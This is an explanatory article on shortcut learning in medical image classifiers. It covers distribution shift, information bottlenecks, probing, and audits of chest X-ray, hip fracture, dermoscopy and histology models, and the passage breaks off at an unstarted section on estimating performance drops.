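# Shortcut learning in medical image classifiers, and whether information bottlenecks remove it

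## What a shortcut is and why it fails when the data change

Shortcut learning occurs when a model bases its predictions on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not what its makers want it to recognise. In medical imaging, the cue can come from the scanner, the imaging protocol, the mix of patients or hospital routines, as *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes. The model can score very well on images like those it trained on and then fail on others. One proposed remedy is the information bottleneck, which limits how much of each image a network can keep during training, in the hope that it will discard irrelevant detail.

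In a hypothetical example, a team trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospitals, with 1,000 images from each. Hospital A admits severe cases, so 900 of its images show pneumonia, compared with 100 at hospital B. Technicians place a round metal tag in the corner of every image at A and a square one at B. Pneumonia leaves a white patch in the lungs, but the patch is so faint that a network relying on it correctly classifies only 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones. The rule "round tag means pneumonia" correctly classifies 90% of each group.

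### Why ordinary training picks the tag

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). For each training image xᵢ the network f outputs a probability of pneumonia. A loss function ℓ turns the gap between that output and the true label yᵢ into a number, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower the average over all n images:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

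This average has no term for which part of the image the classifier used. The tag rule makes 200 mistakes on the 2,000 images and the lung rule makes 400, so ERM favours the tag rule.

A network can also use both cues. If the two cues err independently of each other, a round tag multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 9 and clear lungs divide them by 4, so the odds for a patient with both are still 9 to 4 in favour of pneumonia. Whenever the cues conflict, the tag determines the answer. A network that weighs both cues correctly for these two hospitals therefore gives the same yes-or-no answers as a network that ignores the lungs.

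The tag is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, and it stops predicting the label when conditions change. The hospital is a confounder, a variable linked to both the label (A admits sicker patients) and the look of the image (A uses round tags). The resulting association between round tags and pneumonia is a spurious correlation, meaning that it exists in the data even though pneumonia does not produce round tags. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that the way people assemble a dataset can also create spurious correlations. Suppose an archive keeps an X-ray only if the patient had pneumonia or a portable machine took the picture. Every archived image from a fixed machine then shows pneumonia, even if machine and disease are unrelated in the clinic.

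Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the phenomenon its name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, using it for failures that researchers had discussed as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source, but fails on systematically different images, where the intended rule still works. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the experimenters broke the link between position and shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separated stars from moons in the training pictures, so nothing in those pictures identified shape as the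 intended rule.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute a network's reliance on position or a tag to the training procedure. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, and the usual optimisation method favours simple functions. A sharp-edged metal tag in a fixed corner is a very simple predictor. A larger dataset does not solve the problem by itself, since ten times as many X-rays from A and B would carry the same two tags.

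### Three changes a hospital can meet

The team in the invented case would probably test its classifier on images set aside at random from A and B. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Random ranking scores 50% and perfect ranking 100%. Ranking the images by tag alone gives an AUROC of 90% on the pooled data but 50% inside either hospital, where every image has the same tag. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pooled figure for real chest X-rays from two hospital systems, where 34.2% and 1.2% of images showed pneumonia. Ranking those X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 86.1%.

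The obvious precaution is an external test, which uses images from a hospital, scanner or population that gave no training data. But these images can differ from the training data in several ways, and not all of those differences affect shortcuts. The table shows how the two rules perform under some of them, using an invented number for the effect of blurred lungs.

| What changes | Tag rule correct | Lung rule correct |
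|---|---|---|
| Nothing: new patients at A and B | 90% | 80% |
| New X-ray machines blur the lungs, tags stay | 90% | 65% |
| Pneumonia falls from 50% to 10% of all patients, 90% of the sick still go to A and 90% of the healthy to B | 90% | 80% |
| Half the patients at each hospital now have pneumonia | 50% | 80% |
| A and B exchange their patients but keep their tags | 10% | 80% |

When scanners or protocols differ, the same anatomy produces a different image. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift. It harms even a model with no shortcut, because the patch in the lungs no longer looks as it did in training. In the table, this shift does not affect the tag rule, so in that row alone the shortcut looks more robust than the rule that uses the patch. Acquisition shift can also break the shortcut, since it covers the markings on an image as well as its resolution and contrast, as *RadEdit*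 (2023) notes. If a third hospital uses triangular tags, the tag rule cannot classify its images. The lungs in those images may well be blurrier too, and then a drop in the score does not by itself show whether the tags or the blur caused it.

Prevalence shift means that the disease becomes more or less common while sick and healthy patients each look as they did before. Neither rule's AUROC changes, because AUROC compares sick patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. The share of alarms that are correct does change, even for the model without a shortcut. Under the lung rule, it falls from 80% to about 31% when pneumonia drops from half of all patients to a tenth. Prevalence shift therefore need not reveal that a model uses a shortcut. Castro and colleagues note that if developers know the new disease rate, they can correct for it by weighting sick and healthy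 cases differently in the training loss. Methods that deal with acquisition shift, such as a change of scanner, fail under prevalence shift, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024).

The remaining kind of change is in the link between cue and label. If both hospitals come to see the same share of pneumonia, the tag rule does no better than chance. If they exchange patients, it is wrong nine times out of ten. The lung rule stays 80% accurate in both cases. This kind of change exposes a shortcut and doesn't harm a model that never relied on the cue. The network that weighed both cues does no better than the tag rule because it gives the same yes-or-no answers.

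Much of the technical literature assumes a narrower kind of change called covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, P(X), changes but the probability of the label given the image, P(Y|X), stays fixed. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption. A change in the link between tag and pneumonia breaks it. Before the two hospitals exchanged patients, an X-ray with a round tag and clear lungs probably came from a patient with pneumonia, but afterwards the identical X-ray probably comes from a healthy patient. A method designed for covariate shift can therefore work as intended without removing a shortcut.

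Two other kinds of change in Castro and colleagues' scheme can make a model perform poorly even if it uses no shortcut. Hospitals may label the same image differently, or the same disease may affect the body differently. Neither has a general correction without further assumptions or, for the labels, re-annotating the images. By itself, a poor result on external data is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

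Good performance at a new hospital is weak evidence that a classifier does not rely on a shortcut. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so the drain predicts the diagnosis at the new hospital just as it did at the old one. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to detect the obvious drain instead of the subtle collapsed lung. Such a classifier could pass a test at the new hospital and still miss patients in an emergency department who have no drain yet. Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the diagnosis is different there.

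### Counting in bits

The information bottleneck is based on information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable A is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over its possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits because guessing heads is usually right.

Suppose a clerk tosses a fair coin, A, and writes down the result, B, with an error one time in ten. A reader who hasn't seen the coin has 1 bit of uncertainty about it before reading the note and 0.47 bits after. The difference of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between the coin and the note, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. The mutual information is zero if the clerk errs half the time, but it is the full bit if the clerk always writes the opposite result, because a reader who knows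 this can reverse the note.

The tag in the invented case is such a noisy copy of the label. Half of the patients have pneumonia and the tag is wrong for one in ten, so it carries 0.53 bits about the diagnosis. The lung patch is wrong for one in five and carries 0.28 bits. These figures also show how strongly ERM rewards each cue, because learning to use a cue lowers the average cross-entropy loss by at most the mutual information between cue and label. A network that knows only the overall disease rate has an average loss of 1 bit. Using the tag alone can lower this to 0.47. Adding the lung patch then lowers it to about 0.36, a gain of about 0.11 bits compared with 0.28 if there were no tag, so the shortcut removes most of the incentive to learn the disease.

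After A and B exchange patients, a classifier that relied on the tag is wrong for 90% of patients. The tag still carries 0.53 bits about the diagnosis because, as with the always-wrong clerk, reversing the prediction would usually make it right. Mutual information measures how much a cue tells us about the label under one set of conditions, not whether the cue will mean the same thing when those conditions change.

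Applying this to a network requires its representation Z, the internal code that the network computes from an image X before it predicts the label Y. The information bottleneck (IB) is the principle of keeping I(Z;Y) high and I(X;Z) low, so that the code contains much information about the label and little else about the image. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) turns this principle into a training loss. Limiting what a network keeps may not make it drop the metal tag, even though a diagnosis seems able to do without it, because the tag is the more informative of the two cues by the measure that the bottleneck uses.

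### Present in the representation, or used by the prediction

A model can drop a shortcut either by removing the tag from its representation Z or by keeping the tag in Z but no longer using it for the prediction. Researchers commonly test whether the tag is gone with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover an attribute from Z. If the probe succeeds, Z contains the information, but the model may not use it.

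Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed that race can be predicted from a network's code even when the network has not learned to rely on race. They froze a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, then trained a new final layer, or probe, to predict the patient's race from its code. The AUROC was 78% to 80%, depending on the racial group. A network trained only on everyday photographs gave 77% to 79%, though it cannot have learned anything about race and disease from those. Even a network with random weights gave 67% to 75%. The first result is therefore not enough to show that the disease model relied on race. X-rays contain traces of race, and almost any transformation of them preserves some of those traces. Glocker and colleagues liken a positive probe to a diagnostic test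 with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

The same gap appears outside medicine. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses.

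If Z holds no information about the tag, a prediction that the network computes from Z alone cannot depend on the tag, which is why the bottleneck is attractive as a remedy. But I(X;Z) measures all the information Z keeps about the image, whether or not the prediction uses it. Training that lowers I(X;Z) can first remove details the prediction wasn't using, such as the shape of the ribs or the grain of the film, while the network still diagnoses pneumonia from the metal tag.

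## Audits of trained models: shortcuts found in particular datasets

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 relied partly on lead markers, which are similar to the metal tags in the invented example. Radiographers place these small markers beside the patient to show which side of the X-ray is left, and the style of marker differs between hospitals.

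A positive probe shows only that a network's internal representation contains a cue. To find out whether the model uses the cue, an auditor has to change the cue or its link to the disease and see whether the predictions follow the cue. The best documented audits of medical classifiers differ considerably in how thoroughly they tested this.

### Datasets assembled from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, several research groups built COVID-19 datasets by combining infected patients' X-rays from one collection with uninfected patients' X-rays from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this type, using 408 X-rays of infected patients that other researchers had gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The X-rays of uninfected patients came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital. A network trained on this dataset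 can use any consistent difference between the collections to label every X-ray correctly. Once it does, learning what COVID-19 does to the lungs cannot lower its training loss any further.

The team trained DenseNet-121, a widely used image-recognition network, on this dataset. The network did very well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half of its predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first dataset showed the same gap. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to be cleaner, because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region and one research team had published the images of both groups.

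The team tested some possible causes of this gap. Simpler models generalised no better, so the size of the network was probably not the cause. The task might also have differed between the datasets. X-rays printed in journals are likely to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some patients who test positive have normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

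To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the lead markers, arrows drawn on the published images, and the edges of the picture. In one pair of X-rays, the team then swapped the markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the uninfected patient's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the infected patient's score by more.

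Shoulders sat higher in the infected patients' images, and moving the shoulders in an uninfected patient's image to the top corners multiplied the model's predicted odds of infection by about 700. The marker and shoulder edits are the strongest evidence in the study because they left the lungs unchanged. But they come from single examples, so we can't tell from them how often a marker or a shoulder decided the diagnosis.

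The team also trained a generative network to make uninfected patients' X-rays look like those of infected patients, and the reverse. The network altered the lungs as a radiologist would expect, but it also altered the markers and the image borders. The classifiers reliably changed their predictions on the altered images. Since these features changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

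Unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular remedy, also fails on datasets like this one. It trains a network to remove information about an image's source from the image's code, which also removes information about the diagnosis when source and label coincide.

An image's overall contrast and sharpness depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. Because these properties affect the whole image, developers cannot crop them out or cover them as they can a lead marker. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, call them intrinsic shortcuts. Signs of disease also appear as differences in contrast and edge sharpness, so any method that removes the shortcut has to separate the effects of disease from those of the equipment in the same pixels.

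Zhang and colleagues wanted to find shortcuts before anyone trained a diagnostic model. They randomly split 46,894 chest X-rays without abnormal findings into two halves, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Because none of the images showed disease, the networks could only have learned the altered property. The team then tested these "shortcut detectives" on data from Henry Ford Health, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. The networks separated the two groups with an AUROC between 47% and 56%, close to chance, but separated them perfectly after the team added an artificial difference in contrast or sharpness. Five network designs published between 2014 and 2022 did about equally well, so the newer designs were no less able to learn the cue.

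The sharpness detective separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUROC of 84% on COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and the contrast detective did so with 81%. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, their AUROCs were between 45% and 56%. One of these was the Spanish collection BIMCV, whose infected patients also appear in DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset. DeGrave and colleagues paired them with uninfected patients from another archive and an earlier period, whereas Zhang and colleagues took both groups from the same hospitals and months. How infected and uninfected patients are paired therefore seems to matter more than which hospitals they come from.

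Zhang and colleagues also trained separate diagnostic models on COVIDx and the Henry Ford data. The COVIDx model had an AUROC of 100% on its own test images and 57% to 61% on the three curated datasets. The Henry Ford model scored 78% on its own test images and 75% to 79% on the others. Choosing by internal scores alone would therefore have favoured the model that performed worse on external data. The comparison cannot show how much of the COVIDx model's failure came from contrast and sharpness, because COVIDx may contain other shortcuts and a detective can detect only the cue it was built for.

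### A shortcut that both hospitals share

The Henry Ford model's steady scores don't rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut can also work at a new hospital, as the chest drain does. DeGrave and colleagues warn of the same problem in COVID-19 models.

If 60% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected patients were men at both the training hospital and the external one, a network that classified patients by sex alone would have an AUROC of 60% at both. Its performance would not drop on the external data, even though it detected no signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether this could happen with real X-rays. They trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest, and these networks also worked on images from the other dataset. The position of the patient differed between infected and uninfected people in a similar way in both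 datasets, so the shoulder cue could transfer too.

A model's score on external data can reflect both real signs of disease and shortcuts that the external data shares with the training data. DeGrave and colleagues reason that half of the models' performance disappeared on external data and part of the rest came from shared shortcuts, so only a minority came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This argument is plausible but indirect, because they did not measure the shared part, and some of the lost half could have disappeared because lungs looked different on other machines.

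An auditor can separate a shared cue from the disease by choosing the test patients, even within a single hospital system.

### Scanners and hospital routines

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their model detected fractures with an AUROC of 78%. Using the same method, they also predicted 19 other variables from the images, including the scanner model (100%), the scanner's manufacturer (98%) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (79%). Most of these variables were associated with fracture. Hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order predicted fracture with an AUROC of 89% without any image.

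The 100% is the score for recognising the scanner. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical image representations, states that the scanner predicts fracture perfectly, which is a different and much stronger claim.

To find out whether the fracture model used these variables, Badgeley and colleagues matched the patients in its test set. They paired each image that showed a fracture with one that didn't, from a patient who was as similar as possible. They repeated this several times, making the match stricter each time.

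| How the patients without a fracture were chosen | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 77% |
| Same age and sex | 76% |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 67% |
| Also similar in scanner and other hospital variables | 52% |

In the strictest test, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%). Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had been predicting fractures indirectly, from characteristics of the patients and their care. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this.

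The same procedure gave a different result for a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had trained on X-rays from Adelaide. Its AUROC was 99% with both random and fully matched controls. So ordinary training does not always produce a shortcut, and matching does not always lower a model's performance. The Adelaide team had about twice as many training images, with more fractures among them and partly hand-checked labels. They first cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while the New York model used the entire image at 299 by 299. However, the Adelaide test was less strict because Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on.

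The New York model was also weak by design, because Badgeley and colleagues were comparing many models rather than trying to build the best fracture detector. They used a network trained on everyday photographs to compute 2,048 features for each X-ray, reduced these to the ten combinations that varied most across the images, and gave only those ten to the fracture model. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. This crude compression kept information about the scanner and may well have discarded information about the fracture. An information bottleneck selects for information that predicts the label rather than for variation, but it could still have kept the scanner information because the scanner also predicted the label.

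A model's use of facts that really do predict fracture can still be a problem because, as Badgeley and colleagues point out, a radiologist often knows those facts already. They simulated a doctor who treats the model's output as independent evidence and combines it with the patient's age, symptoms and other traits, thereby counting some of the same evidence twice. This gave an AUROC of 84%, compared with 86% for a single model that handled image and patient data together.

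### Chest drains

Treatment can also leave visible signs in an image, such as the chest drain used for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The team then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one.

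The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 87% overall, 94% for cases with a chest drain and 77% for cases without. Only the patients without a drain could still benefit from an alarm, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless. The overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

The difference between 94% and 77% does not by itself prove that the model used the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected better results for the drained cases partly because the labels for those cases were more reliable. The labels in ChestX-ray14 came from radiology reports, and some images are labeled positive even though the patient had already been treated, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. In such an image, the lung may have re-expanded, leaving the drain as the only visible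 trace of the diagnosis.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) comes closer to showing that models use the drain. In ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, another large public collection, its models gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to patients with a drain, among both men and women, and whether or not the patient had the condition. Better labels for the drained cases would not explain the higher scores for patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. The evidence on those patients comes only from CheXpert, because ChestX-ray14 had no record of drains for patients without pneumothorax. Patients who have had a drain may also differ in other visible ways. Erasing the drain from an image, or adding one, would test its effect more directly, as exchanging lead markers did for COVID-19.

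Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the weak subgroup automatically. They clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and compared error rates. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the drains. The same method did not separate the weak subgroup in arm and leg X-rays, where 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error cluster showed degenerative joint disease.

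*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering of this kind can miss failures. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that does not help with the task, so its features may no longer contain the property that the failures share. Comparing groups by recorded variables has a different weakness, because hospital records do not list every property of an image. The objection to clustering applies most to faults such as a subtle change in image quality, and less to shortcuts, since a model that relies on a cue must keep some trace of it.

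A model can also perform worse on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. The Adelaide hip fracture model, which still performed well after matching, found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone, a rarer type in that dataset. Subtle signs and a shortage of examples are enough to explain these lower rates.

### Surgical ink

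Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet dye before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the dye affected a melanoma classifier that European regulators had approved as a medical device. They used three sets of images, each with 130 moles or melanomas. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the dye raised the melanoma scores and the classifier's specificity fell significantly, meaning that it flagged more harmless moles as melanomas.

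The result matters directly in practice because this was an approved product, not a model that researchers had built for an audit. The output went up with the ink, but the result does not show why. The natural explanation is that doctors had marked melanomas more often than harmless moles in the training images, which would make the ink a shortcut. If the training images contained little ink, the marks could instead be an unfamiliar disturbance that happened to raise the score. Distinguishing these explanations would require counting the inked training images for each diagnosis.

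### Laboratory signatures

Laboratories differ in how they preserve, stain and scan the thin slices of tissue from which pathologists diagnose most cancers. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied the effects of these differences in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals. For six types of cancer, they trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide. The average AUROC ranged from 96.4% to 99.8%, depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 62.3%, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the image networks' performance.

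Howard and colleagues applied several standard methods for evening out stain colours, including conversion to greyscale. The AUROC for recognising the hospital still averaged over 85% for every cancer. Adjusting the colours removed the most obvious part of the hospital's signature but left enough of the rest, such as texture, for a network to identify it.

To measure how far other predictions depended on the signature, Howard and colleagues compared two kinds of cross-validation. In the ordinary kind, researchers split the slides into parts, train on all but one and test on the part left out, so slides from the same hospital appear in both the training and test sets. The second kind keeps all of a hospital's slides in the same part, so every test slide comes from a hospital absent from the training data. The table gives the AUROC for some of the features they tried to predict.

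| Feature | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 79.8% | 50.7% |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 73.3% | 47.0% |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous cell lung cancer | 67.8% | 40.4% |
| Three years without progression, squamous cell lung cancer | 58.9% | 48.5% |
| Mucus-producing tumour type, colorectal cancer | 78.8% | 71.2% |

Of 56 features that the networks could predict with the hospitals mixed, 51 became harder to predict when the team kept the hospitals apart, and 20 were no longer detectable. The average loss across all tested features was 6.9 percentage points, so most of the effects were small. Prediction stayed accurate for features that pathologists can see under the microscope, such as the grade of a kidney tumour or the main types of breast cancer, and for several mutations. The largest losses were in features that have no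 obvious appearance but differ greatly between hospitals.

The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on a mix of hospitals that included Chicago wrongly assigned African ancestry to tissue from Chicago patients of European ancestry more often than networks trained without Chicago slides. This would be expected if the networks recognised Chicago's slides and predicted ancestry from the hospital. The comparison covers only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

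Keeping training and test hospitals separate cannot show whether differences in staining, scanners, tissue handling or patients caused a drop in performance, although Howard and colleagues found in a simulation that an artificial stain outweighed a real biological difference. Some of the mutations are rare, so chance may explain part of the drop for them. Separating the hospitals would also hide a real biological association that exists at only one of them.

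*Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. A slide's institution could be identified with 70% accuracy from the features of a network trained on everyday photographs, and with more than 86% accuracy from those of KimiaNet, which was trained to classify cancers from TCGA slides. This counts against the assumption in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* that networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation, since training on a diagnosis did not remove the hospital signature. However, KimiaNet's features may simply describe tissue of any kind better, and its higher score does not show that its cancer predictions used the hospital signature.

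### Labels that an image cannot show

Hill and colleagues (2024) chose a label for which no medical sign could exist. They trained a network to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided eating refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* recounts that the network succeeded with moderate accuracy.

An aversion to beans does not show up in a knee X-ray, so the network must have used something correlated with it. Age, sex, body weight and the clinic that took the X-ray are candidates, because each can affect both a knee X-ray and a person's diet. The experiment does not identify which of them the network used. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, describes another potential shortcut in predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays and urges care in preparing the images.

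The bean model's saliency maps highlighted parts of the knee, although the knee has no plausible connection to beans. A map that highlights a plausible region is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned medically relevant features. When DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the lungs, that alone did not show that the models had recognised COVID-19. The maps were useful because they suggested cues that the team could test by editing the images.

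### Pretrained and vision-language models

Most of these audits date from 2019 to 2021 and concern networks trained for one task on one dataset. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of data that can be adapted to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in the foundation model's representation can spread to every task that builds on it. The evidence from KimiaNet fits this concern, since its features carried the hospital signature into later tasks. Whether a diagnostic model then uses the signature depends on whether hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the data for its task.

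Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, also fail unevenly. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* tested general-purpose and medically adapted models on chest X-rays, and found that accuracy can collapse on particular findings even when the average is good. Because the labels in ChestX-ray14 are unreliable, the study repeated its main test on a pneumothorax dataset in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. It also gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, so that a difference between groups could not arise just because one group had harder cases. This resembles the matching that exposed the New York hip fracture model, but it does not balance the scanner or the treatment. The test therefore does not show whether the drop in accuracy comes from a shortcut, too few examples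 of a finding, or signs that are hard to see.

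## Performance at other hospitals, on other scanners and in other patient groups

A classifier usually becomes less accurate when it moves to a new hospital. A shortcut that no longer works is only one possible cause, because an external test measures the combined effect of every difference between the hospitals. To measure how much of the drop comes from a shortcut, researchers have to hold some of those differences constant or deliberately change one.

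### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect pneumonia, using X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, the source of ChestX-ray14), Mount Sinai in New York, or both. They tested each network on X-rays of new patients from these two institutions and on X-rays from Indiana University, which supplied no training images for pneumonia detection. The table gives the AUROCs.

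| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0% | 69.5% | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7% | 80.2% | 86.2% | 75.6% |
| Both | 73.3% | 80.5% | 93.1% | 81.5% |

The Mount Sinai network scored 8.5 percentage points lower at the NIH than at Mount Sinai, and the NIH network scored 5.5 points lower at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so a real drop could easily have gone unnoticed. The 95% confidence interval for the Mount Sinai network's score there runs from 67.4% to 83.8%.

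At the NIH, even the network trained there scored only 75.0%, so about 5 of the 8.5 points that the Mount Sinai network lost there may reflect images or labels that are harder for any network. The NIH network lost only 5.5 points at Mount Sinai but scored 10.7 points below the network trained there. Some of this gap may exist because the Mount Sinai network had learned shortcuts specific to its own hospital. The NIH network had also seen far fewer examples of pneumonia, since the whole NIH collection has 1,353 cases and Mount Sinai's has 14,515.

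Mount Sinai also used a looser standard for labelling than the NIH or Indiana did. Its software counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. Having the same radiologists relabel all the test images would remove this difference, but the patients would still differ. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines at the bedsides of patients too ill to be moved, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

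The network trained on both collections had the largest drop, from 93.1% on the pooled test images to 81.5% in Indiana. That was still the highest score of any network in Indiana, and slightly above this network's own score within either training hospital. The drop mainly shows that 93.1% was inflated. Ranking the pooled images by hospital system alone gives 86.1%, and this advantage disappears within any single hospital.

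The share of correct alarms fell much further than the AUROC. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately for each test set so that the network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 48.2% of the local network's alarms were correct, compared with 1.1% in Indiana. Most of this drop comes from the lower disease rate in Indiana, where 1.0% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, which alone would have reduced the share to about 1.7%.

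### Changing the disease rates on purpose

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system that had taken an X-ray. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of the Indiana images. The metal side markers helped the network, but covering them would still leave the hospital easy to recognise. When the team divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

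Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department apart without a single error. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could use the department as a shortcut, just as it could use the hospital.

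These results show that the hospital can be identified from the images, but not that the pneumonia networks used this information. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the team varied the share of cases from each system. The table compares the internal AUROC with the AUROC in Indiana. The column for the hospital alone is calculated from the disease rates.

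| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Ranking by hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 76% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% / 1% | 71% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% / 5% | 50% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% / 9% | 71% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 76% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

When both hospitals had the same rate, the network performed equally well there and in Indiana. As the rates diverged, it did better at the two hospitals and worse in Indiana. Scanners, image quality and labelling rules were the same in all five experiments, so they can't explain the growing gap. This makes the experiment much stronger evidence of a shortcut than any of the ordinary external tests.

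The internal improvement is clear, but the decline in Indiana is less certain. So few patients there had pneumonia that the 95% confidence intervals for 73.2% and 64.1% overlap. Changing the disease rates also changed where the pneumonia cases came from. Each set had 1,000 pneumonia cases, and in the most unequal sets 990 of them came from one hospital. The network learned what pneumonia looks like almost entirely from that hospital's patients and labels, which could account for some of the decline.

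### Estimating the drop without external data

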